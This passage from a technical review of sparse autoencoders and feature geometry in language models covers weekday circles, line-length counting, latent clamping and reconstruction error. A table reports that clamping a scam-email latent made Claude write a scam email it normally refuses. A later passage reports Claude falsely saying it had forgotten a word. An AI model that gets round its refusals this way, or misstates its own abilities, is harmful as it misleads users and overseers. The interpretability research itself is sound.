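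They then tested whether the model uses the space between weekdays to store the time of day. After a prompt such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the weekday's activation vector up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. They also made an equally large change along a direction outside the plane, which they took from the difference between late and early times. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day, but mostly not on the weekday circle.

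Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation vector around the circle in equal steps. At layer 2, the model's output changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between. At layer 28, the output changed more smoothly, but this is weaker evidence of a continuous representation because late layers convert their vectors almost directly into logits. As prompts made it less clear whether an event was on Monday or Tuesday, the vectors moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed close to the line for one of the two days, so uncertain prompts didn't fill the space between the days either.

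The changes in sensitivity are suggestive but not decisive. The logits for weekday names account for part of the pattern, and Gupta and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activation vectors that a network normally produces. The clock-time experiment doesn't depend on that assumption. If the network has seven separate weekday states, seven latents could describe them correctly, and the circle would only be how those states are arranged.

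### Counting characters along a curve

The case for a continuous unit is stronger for a quantity that language models have to compute. Much of their training text has lines of fixed width, so to predict a line break, a model must estimate how many characters the current line contains from tokens that vary in length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers.

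The researchers found ten latents that fire over different ranges of the character count. One fires at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. At most counts, two latents are active. The researchers also averaged the model's activation vectors at each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among them. Reconstructions from the ten latents alone stayed close to the curve, with small kinks near the latents' directions. This resembles the circle example in the case where two latents may fire at once.

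A linear probe could predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but this doesn't establish that a single direction represents the count. Placing 150 distinguishable counts along a straight line would require some very long vectors, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions keeps nearby counts distinguishable and avoids both problems.

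The curve also makes the calculation easier. Claude represents the line width on a second curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. A close match then means the line is nearly full. The rotation raised the highest cosine similarity between the probe directions for count and width from about 0.25 to nearly 1. With only one dimension, a linear transformation could stretch or shift the counts but not rotate them into alignment.

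Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the model's loss only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the vector for the current count with the average vector for another count changed whether the model broke the line. These interventions show that the subspace affects the model's line-break predictions. The rotation is better evidence that the curve is a single unit, because the same weights act on every count.

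Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same representation. They say the description by latents carries a "complexity tax" because it breaks one simple operation into many interactions. But they found the curve through the latents, after making little progress in finding the mechanism with probes and patching alone.

The same family of latents also appeared in dictionaries of other sizes, although some latents split according to line width. The family didn't simply divide into ever narrower ranges, as the circle example might suggest, possibly because each extra latent in the family brings a smaller improvement. A dictionary of limited size can then gain more by representing something else.

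### A circle made of separate features

A circle can also arise from one-dimensional features that occur together in a regular pattern. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, demonstrated this with a small autoencoder, which here was the network being studied. They gave it lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages, and it had to compress each list into 1,000 numbers and then reconstruct it. The researchers set up the data so that each month was a separate yes-or-no feature, but the autoencoder still arranged the twelve month directions in a circle.

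The months form a circle because, in the text, January appears with February and December more often than with August. Principal component analysis of the word lists gives the same circle. The overlap between directions can also be useful. "Christmas" often appears with "December", so "December" helps the autoencoder reconstruct "Christmas". In the earlier toy models, this interference was mostly harmful because the features were unrelated or only simply correlated.

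Overlapping directions can also reduce the penalty from *weight decay*, which penalizes the sum of a network's squared weights during training. Twelve separate directions of length 1 give a sum of 12. If the data vary almost entirely within a plane, projecting all twelve features onto that plane gives a sum of only 2. When Prieto and colleagues gave the autoencoder more dimensions, the month directions became nearly perpendicular and the circular structure disappeared.

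They contrast these *presence-coding* features, which record whether something is present, with *value-coding* features, which record a quantity. As an example of value coding, they trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the network could not have copied a pattern of co-occurrence. It still learned a map of the cities, and a linear probe fitted to some of them predicted the coordinates of the others with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the two map directions reduced accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing them reduced it to 22 percent.

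Part of the disagreement is about how to count features. Prieto and colleagues would describe a continuous circle as two value-coding features, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine. Engels and colleagues would call it one two-dimensional feature, because the sine and cosine are not independent. The two accounts make different predictions, however, when the alternative to a continuous quantity is a set of separate yes-or-no features:

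| Test | Separate features | One continuous quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Train without the pattern of co-occurrence | The circle should disappear | It should remain if the task needs it |
| Give the network more dimensions | The directions should move apart | The circle can remain |
| Move the activation vector between two known values | There need be no meaningful value in between | The network should treat it as an intermediate value |
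| Examine the later computation | Each value may need its own rule | One transformation should work for all values |

The first two tests require training new networks, which takes a lot of compute for large language models. The weekday results on the third test favour separate states. The attention heads that compare character counts with line widths pass the fourth test for a continuous quantity.

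### Finding groups instead of single latents

If a unit has more than one dimension, a dictionary may still contain it as a group of latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In *capture*, a small fixed group reconstructs the whole manifold. For example, a circle of radius 1 centred at (2, 2) has only positive coordinates, so two latents along the axes can reconstruct every point. In *tiling*, each latent covers one stretch of the manifold, as in the time-of-day example. In *dilution*, many redundant latents mix capture and tiling.

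Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse decoder captures a manifold in a $k$-dimensional subspace if $k$ latents span that subspace, the reconstruction error is low, and every pair of latents in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value. For a plane, that limit is one third, so the guarantee doesn't cover the eight latents on the circle, where neighbours have a similarity of 0.71. In tests on planted manifolds, capture was best when about four latents were active at a time. In real language models, the researchers mostly found the fragmented mixture they call dilution.

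They suggest that this also helps explain why training runs learn different latents, since different sets can cover one manifold equally well. The simple circle gives only limited support for this, because if a second run shifted all eight latents by 22.5 degrees, each would still have a similarity of 0.92 to its nearest counterpart, well above the usual threshold of 0.7. The explanation is more plausible for surfaces with more dimensions or fewer latents, and would fit the finding that runs can learn the same subspace but different directions within it.

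Grouping latents by direction can miss a manifold. Four latents spaced evenly around a circle have neighbours with a similarity of zero, so the method that Engels and colleagues used would not connect them. Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by when they fire. They record each latent as on or off, with $s_i = 1$ or $0$, and fit an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

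$$P(s) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_i s_j\right)$$

The number $h_i$ adjusts how often latent $i$ fires. After the model accounts for the other latents, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together, and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other fires. Strong couplings of either sign can indicate that two latents belong to the same group, because latents that cover distant parts of a manifold rarely fire together. In the synthetic tests, the groups matched the planted manifolds and reproduced their shapes. In a language model, the method found both known and previously unknown manifolds.

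A strong coupling doesn't prove that a group forms one continuous unit. Latents for different dog breeds would also rarely be active together, although Engels and colleagues would count the breeds as separate features. Some latents also respond to several manifolds, and for this reason Bhalla and colleagues consider grouping after training unreliable, though they know of no better option at present. Researchers therefore still need to test a candidate group as Gupta and colleagues tested the weekdays, by checking whether the points in between have any meaning in the network.

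## Does the network use these features, and do they account for its behaviour?

Whether a unit is one latent or a group, researchers test its role by changing it and measuring what happens to the output. *Clamping* sets latent $i$ to a chosen value $v$, which changes the activation vector to

$$x' = x + (v - c_i)\,d_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the latent's normal activation and $d_i$ is the direction it writes. Ablation is the case $v = 0$.

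Clamping a silent latent to a high value shows how later layers respond to its decoder direction, but it doesn't test the encoder, because we choose the activation ourselves. Ablation removes whatever the latent contributes on a given input, so its effect also depends on when the latent fires. Li checked this in vision encoders, using altered copies of each autoencoder that kept every decoder direction but moved the encoder rows to other latents. No latent passed the test of having the same effect when ablated as its counterpart in the altered copy, even though both had the same decoder direction.

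### Clamping latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

The two 2023 papers left open whether the method would work beyond small transformers. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the network. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

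One latent fires on errors in computer code. It responds to a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function. Another latent fires on functions that add numbers, including one that only calls another adding function.

The table shows what happened when the researchers clamped some of these latents to a multiple of the highest activation they had observed.

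| Latent | Clamped to | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times its maximum | The model described itself as the bridge |
| Code error | 3 times | It produced an error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5 times | It gave the result that faulty code would have produced without the fault |
| Addition | 5 times | It gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and explained that the function returns a sum |
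| Scam emails | 10 times | It wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |

Templeton and colleagues based their description of each latent only on the texts that activate it, then tested the descriptions on prompts where the latent was normally inactive. The predictions could easily have failed, so their success is good evidence that the later layers respond meaningfully to these directions.

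Clamping is weaker evidence about the network's normal behaviour. Setting a latent to ten times its maximum pushes the activation vector far outside its usual range, and setting it to a negative value gives it an activation that an autoencoder with a ReLU can never produce. The researchers also chose these examples, so they don't show how often clamping a typical latent would have the predicted effect.

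Ablation on ordinary text tests normal behaviour more directly. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone, ending with "John feels", and asked which latents made "sad" more likely than "happy". They first estimated each latent's effect from its *attribution*:

$$\text{attribution}_i = c_i\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x\,(\ell_{\text{sad}} - \ell_{\text{happy}})$$

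The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how quickly the difference between the two logits changes as the activation vector moves. If moving one unit along $d_i$ would raise the difference by 0.2 and the latent's activation is 3, its attribution is 0.6. This assumes the effect grows in proportion to the activation. An ablation measures the actual effect but requires a separate run of the model for every active latent at every token. In the case studies, the two measures had a correlation of 0.8.

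By either measure, the two most important latents were one for a wish to be alone and one for sadness. Excluding latents that fire on the start-of-text marker, the three most active were the one for a wish to be alone, one for "be" in phrases such as "want to be", and one for the word "alone". The last two are less useful for explaining the answer, so a latent's activation is a poor guide to how much it matters.

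### Many directions have a predictable effect

A successful intervention shows that the direction matters, but not that it is a basic unit, as the earlier example of a direction halfway between two features illustrated. Suppose the later layers read a feature along its own direction $f$, and a latent's direction is 60 degrees away from $f$. A push along the latent's direction moves the activation vector only half as far along $f$, so a push of 2 has the same intended effect as a push of 1 along $f$. Researchers can choose the strength of the push, so a badly aligned latent can still pass the test.

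The latent in this example would also move the activation vector 1.73 units perpendicular to $f$. Side effects are therefore often more informative than the intended effect. But they can't reveal every mixture, because two features that always occur together would have the same combined effects whether or not the dictionary had merged them.

The code-error latent could be a mixture. Templeton and colleagues suspect that Claude has many features for different kinds of error, and clamping a latent that combined several of them would still make an error message more likely. Korznikov and colleagues found that latents with partly random directions did about as well as trained ones in an editing test, which is another reason not to treat successful edits as proof that a dictionary is right.

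### What the latents leave out

Even if every latent in a dictionary were a true feature, the dictionary might explain only part of the network's behaviour. The activation vector is the sum of the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and an error $e$. The later layers use both, but the latents describe only $\hat{x}$. In the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance, so the error could account for up to 35 percent. Such errors can affect the network's output, since replacing one layer's activations with a reconstruction greatly increased perplexity in the experiment by Cunningham and colleagues.

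Some of the error comes from features that the dictionary doesn't include. Templeton and colleagues tested this with lists of known concepts, such as the boroughs of London. For each concept, they gave Claude a phrase naming it, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Claude write an explanation of each. A person then judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. Claude can list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of them.

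The missing concepts were mostly rare. In all three dictionaries, a concept had about an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million live latents, that frequency was a little below one occurrence in 12 million words or tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

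A reconstruction can include a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The 60 percent therefore measures the share of boroughs with their own latent, not how much information about London the dictionary can represent.

### The error is partly predictable

Joshua Engels, who also led the study of weekday circles, examined the error itself. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation vector:

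$$\min_B\ \sum \lVert e - Bx \rVert^2$$

A missing feature makes the error predictable. Suppose, for example, that three features have perpendicular directions, and the dictionary reconstructs the first two perfectly but has no latent for the third. The error is then $a_3 f_3$. Since $a_3 = f_3 \cdot x$, multiplying $x$ by a matrix gives this error exactly.

Now suppose the dictionary has a latent for the third feature, but the latent fires only when the feature's strength is at least 0.4. The error is $a_3 f_3$ below that strength and zero otherwise. No matrix can reproduce this pattern, because a linear function can't switch off at a threshold. We would therefore expect missing features to produce linearly predictable errors, while mistakes about when latents should fire tend to produce errors that a linear function can't predict.

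Engels and colleagues tested existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each autoencoder, they fitted a matrix that predicts the reconstruction error from the activation vector, using about 150,000 vectors, and tested it on 97,000 others. It predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. A similar linear fit predicted the squared length of the error much better, typically explaining 70 to 95 percent of its variation. The reconstructions were about 10 percent too short, but this shrinkage accounted for little of the predictable error, which mostly pointed in other directions.

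Larger dictionaries mainly reduced the predictable part of the error. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as the number of latents grew, when the number active per token was held fixed; in other layers it fell somewhat. Larger dictionaries did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If the pattern in the middle layers continues, adding latents will find more of the missing features but never bring the error close to zero.

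To see whether the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error differ in kind, the researchers took a dictionary for which the two parts were about the same size and trained a new autoencoder on each part. The autoencoder trained on the predictable part left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for the other, and its latents scored about 5 points higher on interpretability. This fits the idea that more of the missing features are in the predictable part, but the difference is modest. The unpredictable part still matters, because restoring either part of the error improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

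Engels and colleagues tested whether the encoder, which decides which latents fire, might cause the unpredictable error. They kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoder with a stronger search algorithm. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed the unpredictable part. Nelson and colleagues had more success with a stronger encoder on synthetic data, perhaps because they trained the dictionary together with it. A dictionary trained for a simple encoder may have the wrong directions for a better one. The unpredictable error could also come from features that aren't single directions, and the experiment by Engels and colleagues doesn't establish which explanation is right.

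Being able to predict the error doesn't mean we can interpret it. The matrix $B$ computes a missing vector from the whole activation vector, but doesn't show which properties of the text that vector represents. Predicting the error does help researchers decide what to try next. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small component that is active on every token, because the dictionary may be missing whole subspaces that a sparse description fits badly.

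### Simpler methods on known concepts

If latents give people useful control over a network's concepts, they should help with practical tasks. The two evaluations mentioned earlier, which Peng and colleagues discuss, tested this. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that latents were no better than the activation vectors of Gemma 2 9B as classifier inputs on 113 tasks. Latents also did no better when there were few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. These conditions might have favoured a handful of meaningful latents, since a classifier with fewer inputs has less to learn.

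The second, *AxBench*, by Wu and colleagues (2025), tested steering as well as detection. The task was to make a model bring a given concept into its answer to an unrelated question, for example by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge when a user asks where to go today. A language model judged whether each answer was fluent, responded to the question and included the concept, so the test also captured some of the side effects of steering. The researchers steered with the latent that best predicted the concept's presence in text. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better, and so did *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on suitable answers.

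These results are strong evidence against choosing sparse autoencoders for such tasks by default, but weaker evidence about whether latents are true features. A prompt can draw on everything a language model learned from being trained to follow instructions, which a single direction can't do even if it is exactly one of the network's features. The way Wu and colleagues chose latents may also have put steering at a disadvantage, because a latent that reliably detects a concept isn't necessarily the one that makes the network write about it. Peng and colleagues cite later work by Arad and colleagues, who found that latents steer well if researchers select the right ones.

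Templeton and colleagues had earlier reported a comparison that favoured latents. They took the few examples they had used to find a latent and subtracted the activation vectors of examples without the concept from those of examples with it, which gave a direction. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended, even where the latent succeeded. With so few examples, the difference also includes everything else that distinguishes the texts, such as their length and topic. Both sets of results could hold if latents help mainly when someone has only a few examples and no time to collect more. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that latents had no advantage for detection, even when data were scarce.

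### Concepts that nobody named in advance

Peng and colleagues reply that these evaluations test the wrong use of sparse autoencoders. In each one, a researcher names a concept and then uses a method to detect or produce it. They argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding unknown concepts that answer a question, such as "what makes people click on a headline?"

Peng, Movva and their co-authors had already tested this use. They trained an autoencoder on text embeddings of headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, direct prompting and other alternatives, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

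Other researchers have used latents to examine what language models learn from people. Movva and colleagues analysed data in which people had compared model responses, and found that people often preferred toxic responses and often rejected responses emphasising environmental sustainability. Tjuatja and Neubig compared two sizes of the same language model and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".

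Unreliable latents do less harm in this kind of work. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the latent. A latent that misses half of the relevant headlines would make a poor detector, but it might still lead to a true conclusion about headlines.

For the same reason, success at discovery is weak evidence that latents are true features. A latent that mixes two features might still suggest a useful hypothesis, and labelling the texts would then reveal which of the two mattered. The headline study also measured what readers respond to, and an autoencoder can help with that without having found the units the embedding model uses.

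Studies of a network's own computation are more relevant. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined a language model writing a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model plans the rhyme before it begins the second. Interventions confirmed this. When the model added 36 and 59, it got 95 by combining two latents that few people would have thought to train probes for, one representing a final digit of 5 and the other a sum of roughly 40 and 50.

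Templeton and colleagues found an unexpected latent in a similar way. They asked Claude to forget a word, and it said it had, although a transformer can't forget a word on request. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers clamped it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Clamping a latent for honesty also produced a truthful answer. The experiment shows that both latents can influence the answer, but not that internal conflict caused the original false claim.

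Laboratories have drawn different conclusions about how much effort the method deserves. Peng and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team responded to the negative results in 2025 by making sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Researchers at Anthropic have continued to use related tools, including the crosscoder in the 2026 study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters. That study explained one mechanism in a 2024 model, so it isn't evidence of how much Anthropic relies on latents when assessing its newest models.

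### Methods that describe the computation

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's state at one layer, but not how the network computes the next state from it. The effect of a latent before an MLP on a latent after it depends on which neurons the other active latents have switched on, so we can't work it out from the two latents' directions alone. This may partly explain why Cunningham and colleagues found no meaningful connections when they passed latent directions through an MLP.

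A transcoder avoids this problem because it predicts the MLP's output $y$ from the MLP's input $u$, using a few active latents:

$$y \approx \sum_i c_i(u)\,d_i$$

Each latent reads from the MLP's input and writes to its output, so it performs part of the layer's computation. If latent $i$ has activation $c_i$ and writes $c_i d_i$ to the residual stream, and latent $j$ in a later transcoder reads with encoder row $w_j$, the direct effect of $i$ on $j$'s weighted sum is $c_i\,(w_j \cdot d_i)$, apart from normalisation. The factor $w_j \cdot d_i$ is the same for every text. If it is 0.5 and $c_i$ is 2, latent $i$ adds 1 to the sum. Researchers can therefore trace a calculation from latent to latent, as Lindsey and colleagues did with latents of this kind.

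An accurate imitation would be better evidence about computation than an accurate reconstruction, but it still wouldn't identify the network's own units. For example, there are two ways to find the larger of two numbers with one ReLU:

$$\max(a,b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$$

If the network used the first formula and the transcoder used the second, their outputs would match on every input, but the ReLU in one would be active exactly when the ReLU in the other was inactive. Comparing outputs can't distinguish the two formulas, so researchers also have to intervene inside the original network.

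*Parameter decomposition* works on the weights themselves. It splits a weight matrix into a sum of components,

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n$$

and looks for components that are simple and of which only a few are needed on any one input. If the network's output stays the same after we remove all the components that a given input supposedly doesn't need, the remaining ones are enough to explain that output. The components can also add up exactly to the original weights, so the method need not leave an unexplained remainder as a sparse autoencoder does.

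This approach could help with features that are not single directions. In the earlier time-of-day example, eight latents describe positions on a circle, but one rotation moves every time forward by three hours. A decomposition of the weights could represent that rotation as one component, because the network uses it for every time. However, the method still depends on assumptions about what counts as a simple component and how few an input should need. As with the sparsity penalty, a wrong assumption could produce a tidy description that doesn't match the network's mechanisms.

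A third approach keeps the ordinary autoencoder but uses the network's weights to interpret its latents. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare each latent's encoder with the vectors for input tokens, which shows the words it responds to. They also compare its decoder direction with the weights that produce the logits, as Bricken and colleagues did for the Arabic latent.

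Researchers looked for latents that promote a small group of related tokens, such as different spellings of "http". On average, about a quarter of the latents in each layer of the two Gemma 2 models met the output criteria. That share depends on cutoffs the researchers chose, so the other three quarters aren't necessarily meaningless. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was near zero in the first layers and over 50 percent in the last. Early latents in Llama tended to match input tokens instead, so a description based only on what a latent promotes would miss their role.

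Other latents affect which positions the network takes information from. An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position, and takes more information from positions whose keys match. Liu and Deng multiplied the decoder directions by the query and key weights of the next layer to find latents that should strongly affect this comparison. Such a latent might have no clear connection to any word, and could look uninterpretable from its examples.

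They then tested both kinds of prediction with ablations. They compared each latent with a control latent from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of the same length. For latents linked to particular output tokens, ablation changed the relevant logit more than ablating the control did in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. For latents with a predicted role in queries, the median ratio of the change in attention to that caused by ablating the control was at least 43. For keys, it was at least 9.

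Unlike a description of the text that activates a latent, these tests use the network's weights to predict what the latent does, and their controls could have shown the prediction to be wrong. But the controls were other latents from the same dictionary. Any direction, even a mixture of features, can be multiplied by the weights, and the result may correctly predict what happens when we remove that direction. To learn whether the trained dictionary has found better units than other dictionaries, researchers would have to run the same test on latents from those dictionaries, including ones with random directions.
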